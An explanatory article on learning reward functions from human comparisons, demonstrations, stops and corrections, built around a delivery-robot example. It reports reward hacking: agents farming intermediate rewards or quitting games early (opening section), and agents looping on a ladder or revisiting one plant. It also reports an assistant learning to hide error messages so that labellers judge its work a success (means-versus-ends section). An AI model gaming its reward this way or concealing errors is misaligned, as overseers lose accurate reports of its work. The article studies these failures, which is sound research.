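# Identifying a reward function from human corrections, and the assumptions made about labeller rationality

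## Learning a reward function from human choices

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their feedback. The system represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of behaviour, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function in advance, and the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. In reward learning, labellers, the people whose feedback trains or corrects the system, pick the better of two answers, steer a robot by hand, or press a stop button, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their choices.

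Researchers began learning rewards from human choices because hand-written rewards go wrong even in simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of camera images and joint angles corresponds to a clean table. An engineer can write a rough approximation, but a system that optimises it will often score well and leave the table dirty. This is usually called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases from games and simulations, including agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without finishing the task and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

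### From labels to behaviour

Christiano's group used a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs three processes at the same time. The system acts and produces trajectories, which are complete courses of behaviour such as a robot's path or a model's answer. Software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories, and a person marks which clip in each pair is better. A neural network called the reward model adjusts its scores to fit the choices collected so far, while the system keeps training against the current scores.

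Learning a reward function from human choices reduces the amount of feedback people have to give. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and that 30 minutes to five hours of human time was enough for each experiment, with feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and demonstrating one is harder still when the robot has a different number of legs from a person, but people can recognise a good backflip when they see it.

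Developers train language models with the same loop, split into stages. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current version November 2026) treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. It then had labellers compare responses to 33,000 prompts and used the comparisons to train the reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In the last stage, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its errors.

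RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly contributes style and the subtler preferences that people find hard to quantify. Human choices are the only evidence available in those cases.

### A delivery robot with two unknown weights

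A reward model for language has far too many parameters to follow by hand, so it helps to have a case with two. Imagine a robot that carries parcels across an office building. The people who work there care about two things: how many minutes a route saves compared with the usual way round, and how many metres of carpet the robot's dirty wheels cross. Measurable properties of a trajectory like these are called features. Suppose that the reward is linear in them, meaning that it is a weighted sum:

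reward = w1 × minutes saved + w2 × metres of carpet crossed

The robot can measure both features but is not given either weight. A human reader will guess that w1 is positive and w2 is negative, but cannot say how many minutes a metre of clean carpet is worth. The robot starts without even a guess about the signs. This example uses three routes.

| Route | Minutes saved | Metres of carpet |
|---|---|---|
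| Usual way round | 0 | 0 |
| Across the corner | 3 | 2 |
| Straight across | 4 | 6 |

Much of the theory uses this linear form with more features. For instance, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the features of every step along a trajectory, discounting later steps, and multiplies the totals by the weights. The form cannot represent the preferences of someone who minds the first muddy metre a great deal and the tenth hardly at all, unless the designer adds a feature for that.

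### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating seemingly different kinds of feedback, such as picking the better of two routes, shoving a robot aside and switching it off, as one kind of evidence. In their view, a person who gives feedback is choosing one option out of several, often without thinking of it that way, and tends to choose an option that scores well on the reward function the learner is trying to find.

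To use this idea, the designer of the learner has to specify a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the collection of options the person is assumed to have chosen from. The grounding is a rule that translates each option into trajectories. It is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a shove or a spoken sentence is not a trajectory.

The remaining ingredient is a model of how well people choose. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

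P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the trajectory that the grounding assigns to it, r is the reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that they err approaches zero.

With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies the reward models described above:

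P(option 1 over option 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r1 − r2)))

If the first option's reward is higher by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

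Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model by considering a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the shortfall itself. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This derivation is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about someone's mistakes, but it is not evidence that real mistakes follow the formula. In one respect they plainly do not, because the model implies that errors die out as the gap in reward between options grows, whereas people still press the wrong key now and then. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which caps the predicted rate of correct answers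 at 95%, however large the gap.

Once there is a formula for how likely each choice is under each reward function, Bayes' rule runs it backwards:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

After seeing a choice, the learner's belief in a reward function is proportional to its earlier belief times the probability of that choice under that reward function. Suppose the robot is considering two candidate rewards and thinks them equally likely. In one, crossing a metre of carpet cancels out the benefit of saving a minute (w1 = 1, w2 = −1). In the other, it cancels out half that benefit (w1 = 1, w2 = −0.5). The robot shows someone the usual route around the carpet and the route straight across it, and the person picks the usual route.

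Under the first candidate, the straight route scores −2 and the alternative scores 0, so a person with β = 1 would choose the alternative 88% of the time. Under the second, the straight route scores +1 and the alternative 0, so the same person would choose the alternative only 27% of the time, by mistake. Seeing the person choose the alternative therefore raises the robot's belief in the first candidate from 50% to 77%. A second identical choice raises it to 91%, provided the two choices are independent given the reward. If the robot had assumed β = 3, a single choice would have raised it to 95%, so the speed of learning depends partly on how rational the robot assumes the person to be.

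Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to track the probability of each one. Most systems, including the usual reward models for language, keep only the best-fitting reward function. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) instead trains a neural network to approximate the full probability distribution over reward functions, using comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together.

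### What each kind of feedback rules out

The logic is easiest to see if the person never errs. Every choice then becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must score at least as well as everything else in the choice set. Take the comparison just described. The usual way round scores 0 and the straight route scores 4w1 + 6w2, so the person's choice means that

4w1 + 6w2 ≤ 0, or equivalently w2 ≤ −(2/3) × w1

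If saving time has any value, a metre of carpet is at least as bad as 40 extra seconds. On a graph of w1 against w2, the boundary of this inequality is a straight line through the origin, and the inequality rules out all the weights on one side. The weights consistent with all the feedback so far make up the feasible set. Larian and colleagues show that demonstrations, stop signals and corrections reduce to inequalities of the same type when β is very large.

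A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produces to show what they want. If someone drives the robot across the corner of the carpet, the choice set is every route they could have driven, and the learner gets an inequality for each alternative. The penalty for each metre of carpet must be equivalent to at least 15 seconds of travel time, because the person chose the corner route over the straight one, and at most 90 seconds, because they chose it over the usual route around the carpet. Combined with the earlier comparison, this gives a range of 40 to 90 seconds.

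How much feedback reveals about the reward depends on the alternatives the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with a rug, where the unknown reward has weights for the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. One comparison between two paths rules out every reward function under which walking over the rug is good, but it leaves the weight on the goal open because both paths end there. A demonstration also shows that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have taken a path that never reaches it.

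A correction is a change that a person makes to what the system did or was about to do. Suppose the robot sets off straight across the carpet, and someone pushes it sideways so that it crosses only the corner. The learner can conclude at least that the person prefers the corner route to the straight one, which again implies a carpet penalty of 15 seconds or more. Whether it can conclude more depends on which other pushes it assumes the person could have made.

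A stop signal halts the system without showing what it should have done. The choice set that Jeon and colleagues propose has two members, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the route the robot was on, and pressing the button grounds to the robot standing where it is for the rest of the available time. This grounding can lead to badly wrong inferences. Suppose a parked robot loses ten minutes because somebody has to walk over and fetch the parcel. Someone who stops the robot at the edge of the carpet then appears to prefer losing ten minutes to saving four by crossing six metres of carpet. That implies they would give up at least 140 seconds to avoid each metre, but the same person's demonstration implied at most 90. The only weights that satisfy both constraints are zero for both time and carpet.

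The person has not made a mistake here. They pressed the button to send the robot another way, but the grounding treats the press as a choice to park it for good. In Baur and colleagues' model, a person is more likely to intervene the further the robot's actions fall short of the best ones available. The stop is then evidence that the robot could have been doing much better, which is compatible with a carpet penalty of 40 to 90 seconds. The same button press therefore supports different conclusions about carpets, depending on a modelling decision that the person never sees. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get the choice set wrong because nobody observes it.

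The framework also cannot represent some things people might want to express. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the framework cannot encode a tie for best among several options, or a full ranking, and proposes partial orderings in place of single choices. This allows more kinds of feedback, but still requires deciding which options each piece of feedback was a choice between.

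A designer who wants to learn a reward function this way therefore needs to know which kind of feedback takes the least of people's time to identify the reward, and how much of the reward any amount of feedback can identify. The designer also needs to know what the learner must assume about the people giving the feedback, both about the options they had in mind and about how reliably they choose. Suppose one colleague sends the robot round the carpet and another sends it straight across. A learner can treat them as a single noisy judge who made one mistake, or as two people who disagree about how much avoiding the carpet matters, and the two labels are consistent with either assumption.

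## How much of a reward function feedback can identify

Part of a reward function is identifiable from a given kind of feedback if unlimited feedback of that kind would determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study identifiability by comparing pairs of reward functions. If two reward functions would lead people to give the same feedback in the same proportions, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. Such reward functions form an equivalence class, and a learner can at best identify the class containing the true reward function.

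Whether feedback identifies enough of the reward function depends on what the learner needs. The most demanding target is the exact reward for every step, followed by the ranking of trajectories from best to worst, and then the best policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. For the delivery robot, the exact reward means both weights, w1 for minutes saved and w2 for metres of carpet. The ranking means knowing that the corner route beats the usual way round, which beats going straight across. The best policy is to take the corner.

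### Differences that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose the true weights are w1 = 1 and w2 = −1, so that the corner route scores 1, the usual route 0 and the straight route −2. Doubling both weights changes the scores to 2, 0 and −4 but leaves the ranking and the best policy the same, even when the robot is uncertain about outcomes. It changes only how often the labeller makes mistakes. A labeller with β = 1 prefers the corner route to the usual one 73% of the time under the original weights and 88% of the time under the doubled ones. The learner can infer the scale from this difference only if it already knows β, since halving β would cancel the doubling.

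Adding a constant to the score of every complete trajectory does not change how labellers choose, because the gaps between scores stay the same. For example, adding 10 points to routes that score 1, 0 and −2 gives 11, 10 and 8.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. The designer attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to each place, and the robot gains the potential of the place it enters and loses the potential of the place it leaves:

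r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step, a is the action, s′ is the situation afterwards, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1, and a doorway on the corner route has a potential of 5 while everywhere else has 0, the robot gains 5 points on reaching the doorway and loses 5 on leaving it, so the corner route still scores 1. The robot would deliver parcels exactly as before, though someone reading the shaped reward function might conclude that people value doorways. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

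### What unlimited comparisons and demonstrations determine

Comparisons reveal a great deal if labellers are Boltzmann-rational, because the Bradley–Terry formula also runs backwards, from the probability p of a choice to the gap in reward behind it:

r1 − r2 = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

If β = 1 and people pick the corner route over the usual one 73% of the time, the corner route's total reward, or return, must be 1 higher than the usual route's. If they pick the straight route over the usual one 12% of the time, the straight route's return must be 2 lower than the usual route's. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states a general result from Skalse's group that the full set of choice probabilities determines the returns of all trajectories, up to a constant added to all of them. That is enough to determine the best policy.

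The rewards for individual steps are still determined only up to potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that people could remove this ambiguity too by comparing fragments of trajectories, including a single step with doing nothing. Such a comparison would reveal the five points for entering the doorway.

Demonstrations leave more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose an automatic door opens for the robot half the time and jams otherwise. A reward of 2 when it opens and 0 when it jams averages 1 per attempt, and so does a reward of 100 when it opens and −98 when it jams. Demonstrators must decide whether to try the door before they know if it will open, so they behave identically under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves this average S′-redistribution, and it is possible only if the reward can depend on a step's outcome.

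A reward function can fit demonstrations without explaining them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities as one member of this equivalence class. If a driver turns left at a junction 80% of the time, a reward of ln 0.8 (about −0.22) for left and ln 0.2 (about −1.61) for right reproduces the driving perfectly. This reward records the driver's habits but not the goals behind them.

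The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a single, fixed environment.

| Unlimited feedback | What stays open | Does it determine the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any two fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting point; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
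| Faultless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least all of the above, and scale | Not always |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Faultless demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best where the demonstrator goes | Yes, where the demonstrator goes |

Labellers who make mistakes can reveal more than labellers who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes indicates the size of the gap in reward between two options. People who often confuse two routes must find them nearly equal, whereas faultless labels give only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the Boltzmann model and on unlimited data, and that many other patterns of error would not reveal the size of the gap.

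They also point out that ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function leads to the same result in use. A designer could therefore reply that good behaviour is all anyone needs, even if the true reward function stays unknown. The "yes" entries in the table support that reply when the environment is fixed and labellers choose as the model assumes.

Even there, it assumes that the robot can carry out the best policy. With w1 = 1, perfect demonstrations of the corner route fit both w2 = −1 and w2 = −0.6. If a ladder blocks the corner, the robot needs to know the second-best route, which is the usual way round if w2 = −1 and straight across if w2 = −0.6. Practical training methods also often miss the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

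### Three failures of the usual preference model

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons can fail to determine the best policy, even in the environment where people made them. They study the usual model, in which the label for two equally long clips depends only on the total reward in each.

Feedback can fail to identify a reward function when labellers never err. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action is equally likely to earn a prize or lose 10. The risky action averages +0.5 if the prize is 11, which makes it better than the safe one, and −0.5 if the prize is 9, which makes it worse. In both cases, faultless labellers rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so their labels cannot determine which action is better.

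Knox and colleagues show that preferences between clips can fail to identify the reward function even without chance events, if the clips are too short. Suppose a robot can leave a room in one step, losing 10 points, or in two steps, losing 4 points on each. The two-step exit is better. If the robot lost 6 points on each of those two steps instead, the one-step exit would be better. People comparing single steps will prefer a step from the two-step exit in both cases, so the labels are the same.

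Tasks that can end early cause a different failure, which noisy labels do not fix. If the agent loses 1 point for every step in a maze, the best policy is to head for the exit. If 2 points are added to every step, each step earns 1 point, and the best policy is to stay in the maze. The two clips in a comparison have the same length, so both gain the same amount and the choice probabilities do not change. The added constant in the carpet example was harmless because each complete route received it once, but here longer trajectories receive it more often.

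Knox and colleagues found that the usual model performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind unless they added a workaround. They suspect this weakness partly explains why researchers often force every task to have a fixed length. The finding is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for fragments, which allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths. A three-step fragment would gain 6 points and a two-step fragment only 4, which would change the choice probabilities.

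Finally, feedback can fail to identify the discount factor, γ. Suppose a robot can have 1 point now or 2 points three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 1.46 now, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.7, it is worth about 0.69, so waiting is worse. If each clip contains only one step, no reward in it is discounted, and the labels are the same for every γ. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models had one-step clips. This is harmless if a single answer is the entire task, but if the model must trade a better answer now against a better conversation later, the labels don't determine how much weight the later conversation should get.

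### A building with no carpet

The reply that good behaviour is enough is weaker when the robot moves to another building. In a building with no carpet, every route crosses zero metres of it. Even if people compared all the routes there, the robot would learn that saving time is good, but w2 could be any number. Reward functions with w2 = −1 and w2 = +5 rank the routes there in the same order.

Suppose the robot is then moved to the building with the carpet. With w1 = 1 and w2 = +5, the straight route scores 34, the corner route 13 and the usual way round 0, so the robot drives straight across. If the true weights are 1 and −1, this route earns −2, while the corner route would have earned 1. The robot behaved perfectly in the first building, and testing it there for longer would not have revealed the problem.

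Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear rewards like the robot's. Suppose two trajectories in the second environment differ in features in a way that no weighted combination of the feature differences between trajectories in the first environment can produce. Then some reward function satisfies all possible feedback from the first environment but violates feedback from the second. The proof constructs one by finding a direction in weight space that doesn't affect any comparison in the first environment, then moving the true weights along it until a comparison in the second environment comes out wrong. In the building without carpet, that direction is w2.

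To learn w2, the robot needs routes that cross different amounts of carpet. If every route crossed exactly ten metres of carpet, w2 would be as undetermined as before.

To check how typical the problem is, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small grid layouts with two types of cell and calculated the feasible set of reward weights that would remain in each after all optimal demonstrations. This set was a thin wedge in some layouts and a large region in others. They also used simulated, faultless feedback in a 6-by-6 grid world to measure regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward, on layouts kept out of training. An algorithm that chose which layouts to teach in achieved zero regret, while spreading the same number of queries evenly over the layouts left substantial regret.

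The difficulty is even greater if rewards can depend on how a step turns out. The two reward functions for the automatic door both averaged 1 per attempt when the door opened half the time. In a building where it opens 90% of the time, one averages 1.8 and the other 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data cannot rule out S′-redistribution, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Designers can prevent this failure by making the reward depend only on the situation and the action, though that limits what the reward function can express.

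Demonstrations in varied environments can also resolve the ambiguity, and earlier work found that as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding. Its algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable, it requests the next demonstration wherever one is predicted to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantees assume that the designer has listed the right features and knows how reliably the demonstrator acts. If a new environment depends on something absent from all the available ones, the learned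 reward can still be wrong there in a way that more demonstrations will not correct.

In many applications, people can give demonstrations in only one place. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track and a car that must then drive on city streets. To define which reward is transferred, the designer must fix a normalisation, a convention that selects one member of the equivalence class. This choice does not affect behaviour on the track but can affect it on the streets, so the designer must justify it with something other than the demonstrations.

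### Acting on an ambiguous reward

When more feedback is unavailable, a learner can still account for its uncertainty about the reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across all reward functions in the set.

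Earlier feedback implied that people would give up between 40 and 90 seconds to keep the robot off a metre of carpet. Suppose a new shortcut saves 5 minutes and crosses 5 metres of carpet. Taking it gains a net 1.7 minutes at 40 seconds per metre, but loses 2.5 minutes at 90. The robust choice is to decline, since that forgoes at most 1.7 minutes, while taking the shortcut could lose 2.5. A learner that had happened to settle on 48 seconds would have taken the shortcut, with no indication of how much it was risking.

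Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who prefers one way of driving along a road to another by 0.39 points. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could have produced an error of about 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback does not settle which way of driving Alice prefers. The algorithm cannot resolve this, but its worst-case error shows the designer how much is still unknown. So far, the algorithm covers only problems in which the learner estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

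### Means mistaken for ends

A worst-case calculation protects people only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. A learner with the wrong model of how people choose can rule out the true function, and unlimited data will then make the learner confident in the wrong one.

When people compare clips of a robot's behaviour, they care about what each clip is likely to lead to. Most people would rather see a delivery robot waiting at the lift with a parcel than sitting in the mail room, although nobody values waiting at lifts for its own sake. Reaching the lift is an instrumental goal, which people want as a means to the terminal goal of delivering the parcel, which they want for itself. The usual preference model attributes each choice to reward inside the clip, so it assigns reward to waiting at the lift.

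Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example of how badly this can turn out. It has three states, which could be the mail room, the lift and the recipient's desk. Time in the mail room earns 0, time at the lift earns -1, and reaching the desk earns a large reward, say 100. After a delivery, the robot returns to the mail room and has a 1% chance at each step of getting another parcel. A robot that delivers every parcel earns about 0.97 per step on average.

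Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for being at the lift. Under this reward, delivering parcels earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the lift earns 5, so a robot that maximises it will never deliver anything. Its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the chance to earn it is rare enough.

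They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by its reward plus the future reward they expect from its last state, but the learner assumes they count only the reward within the clip. With unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward for each state becomes its expected future reward, up to a constant. This resembles potential shaping, which would give the robot points for reaching the lift and take them back when it left. Under the learned reward, however, the robot keeps those points when it leaves and can collect more by staying.

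Real training runs have produced the same pattern. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reaching a key requires climbing a ladder. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent had to water tomatoes in a grid world. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato, but the learned reward counted every visit. The agent kept revisiting a single plant, even after learning from a large set of preferences. These are small environments, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a system can repeat a promising intermediate step but can rarely repeat the final success.

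One remedy is to use a preference model closer to how people choose. Knox and colleagues assume that people prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best available. They compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the car has not hit anything yet, while theirs predicts that people will prefer the second. They prove that unlimited labels that follow their model determine the best policy, with or without noise, even if the discount factor is unknown. This is because clips made up entirely of best decisions rank highest. In a delivery game, their model also predicted human labellers' choices better than the usual model did and led to better policies.

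Learning a reward function from feedback requires labellers to recognise good decisions, which becomes harder as tasks exceed their expertise. They also need to see what happened. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If labellers take the absence of error messages as a sign of success, the learned reward function will reward hiding them. Modelling what labellers can see helps in some cases, but in others enough ambiguity remains to allow arbitrarily high regret.

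Labels can also reflect habits that have nothing to do with reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention and from default leanings towards one option. Suppose people choose the clip on the left 73% of the time. Its reward may be higher by 1, or the two rewards may be equal and people may lean towards the left. If that leaning is strong enough, the left clip may even have the lower reward. More labels with the clips in the same positions would not distinguish these explanations, but swapping the clips would reveal a preference for the left.

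## What a single correction tells the learner

When someone pushes a conventional robot arm off its path, the arm gives way, then returns to the same path once they let go. Its controller treats the push as a disturbance, like an accidental bump. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that this wastes information. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and if the robot chose its path by maximising a reward function, a wrong path suggests a wrong reward function. A robot that updates its reward weights after a push can apply the correction elsewhere. For example, if someone pushes it closer to one table, it will move closer to the next table without a second push.

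How far the weights should move depends on how the learner interprets the push.

### Three readings of one push

The delivery robot example needs a few more routes to show the difference. Suppose a push can put the robot on any of the routes below, depending on how hard the push is. The 0-, 2- and 6-metre routes are, in order, the usual way round, the corner route and the straight route from before.

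| Metres of carpet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |

The robot sets off straight across, and someone pushes it onto the corner route. We assume this person puts some value on saving time, so the unknown is how many seconds they would give up to keep the robot off a metre of carpet.

The simplest reading is that the corrected route is better than the original. This again gives one inequality: avoiding a metre must be worth at least 15 seconds.

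We can make the stronger assumption that the person chose the best of all the available pushes, which gives an inequality for every other route. They could have pushed harder to get the 1-metre route, which takes 1.2 minutes longer than the corner, so a metre is worth at most 72 seconds. They could have pushed more gently to get the 3-metre route, which is 0.4 minutes faster than the corner, so a metre is worth at least 24 seconds.

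The most cautious reading uses only the direction of the push. The learner assumes that a small move towards less carpet would be an improvement, but assumes nothing about how far the robot should go. The next route in that direction crosses 4 metres of carpet and takes 18 seconds longer than the straight one, so avoiding a metre of carpet is worth at least 9 seconds.

The stronger readings fail when people push too hard. Suppose avoiding a metre is worth 60 seconds to this person, and the robot is on the 3-metre route. They want it on the corner route but push it all the way to the usual way round. By their own values this is worse, since the 3-metre route scores 0.4 and the usual way round scores 0. Only the directional reading is still consistent with the true value of 60 seconds.

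| Reading of the push | Straight route to corner | 3-metre route to usual way round |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the original | At least 15 seconds | At least 68 seconds |
| Best of all available pushes | 24 to 72 seconds | At least 108 seconds |
| Right direction only | At least 9 seconds | At least 24 seconds |

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) calls this over-correction and explains why it gets more likely as learning succeeds. Even a clumsy shove helps when the robot is far from the desired path, but only a small, precise push helps when it is close. Pushes that point in a helpful direction always make up half of all possible pushes, however close the robot is.

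### From a push to a whole path

The learner still needs a grounding that turns a push at one moment into a complete path. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every displacement the person could have caused at that moment. They ground each displacement in the path closest to the original that passes through the displaced point and keeps the same start and end:

ψ(Δq) = ξ + A⁻¹Δq

Here ξ is the robot's original path, Δq is the displacement, and the matrix A defines closeness in a way that links neighbouring points. The full formula has extra terms that hold the two ends in place. Suppose a path has five waypoints and someone pushes the middle one 2 metres sideways. If only that waypoint moved, the displacements would be 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0. One common measure adds up the squared differences between neighbouring displacements, which gives 8 in this case. Displacements of 0, 1, 2, 1 and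 0 give 4, the lowest possible total, so the whole path bends.

Under this grounding, every path in the choice set ends where the original did, so a correction, unlike a demonstration, cannot show whether the destination is right. The bent path is also a guess at what the person wants, because someone who pushes the robot around a chair may have no objection to the rest of its path.

With the corrected path in hand, the learner can update its weights. Losey and colleagues treat the true weights as a hidden quantity and each push as an observation of it, but the exact solution takes too long to compute while a person is holding the arm. Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues therefore proposed a simple approximation in 2017:

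new weights = old weights + η × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

The step size η sets how much a correction changes the robot's weights. Suppose the delivery robot starts with w1 = 1 for minutes saved and w2 = 0 for metres of carpet, so it goes straight across the carpet. A push onto the corner route changes the features from (4, 6) to (3, 2), a difference of −1 and −4. With η = 0.15, the new weights are 0.85 and −0.6. The robot will now accept a delay of up to 42 seconds to avoid a metre of carpet, so it will take the corner route next time.

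The push also lowered the weight on time from 1 to 0.85, although the person was not trying to change the speed. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is worse on a real arm, where a person can hardly change one thing without changing others. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of dragging an arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. To address this, Losey and colleagues update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct. In the carpet example, this leaves w1 at 1 and sets w2 to −0.6, or 36 seconds per metre. According to Ngui and colleagues, updating one feature at a time reduced unintended learning. It works less well if someone wants to change two things with one push.

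### Why slightly better answers are enough to act well

The same update appeared earlier in research on search engines. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, consider systems whose users improve on the answer they are given without producing the best possible one. If a search engine shows results A, B, C and D and the user clicks B and D, the user would presumably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other order may be better still. The algorithm, the preference perceptron, adds the features of the improved answer to its weights and subtracts those of the answer it gave.

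Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a correction by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. With a carpet penalty of 60 seconds per metre, the straight route scores −2 and the best route scores 1, so the possible improvement is 3. A timid push onto the 4-metre route, which scores −0.3, achieves 57% of it. If every correction achieves at least a share α, apart from a shortfall s_t in round t, the average regret over T rounds satisfies

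average regret ≤ (1 / (αT)) · Σ s_t + 2L‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where L is the greatest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector.

The proof bounds the growth of the learned weight vector. The system always gives the answer that scores highest under its current weights, so the improved answer cannot score higher under those weights. The dot product of the update and the current weights is therefore never positive, and the squared length of the weight vector grows by at most 4L² per round. After T rounds, its length is at most 2L√T. The dot product of the learned and true weights grows in each round by exactly the true improvement that the user made. Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, the improvements total at most 2L√T · ‖w*‖. Users achieve at least a share α of the possible improvement, so the total regret is at most 1/α times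 that amount, plus the shortfalls.

Suppose L and ‖w*‖ are both 1, every correction achieves at least half of the possible improvement, and there are no shortfalls. The bound on average regret is then 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even if users always supply the best answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this by constructing a sequence of situations that each depend on a different weight, so a correction in one does not help in the next. Over-corrections enter the bound as shortfalls. If they keep happening at a steady rate, their term does not shrink with more rounds.

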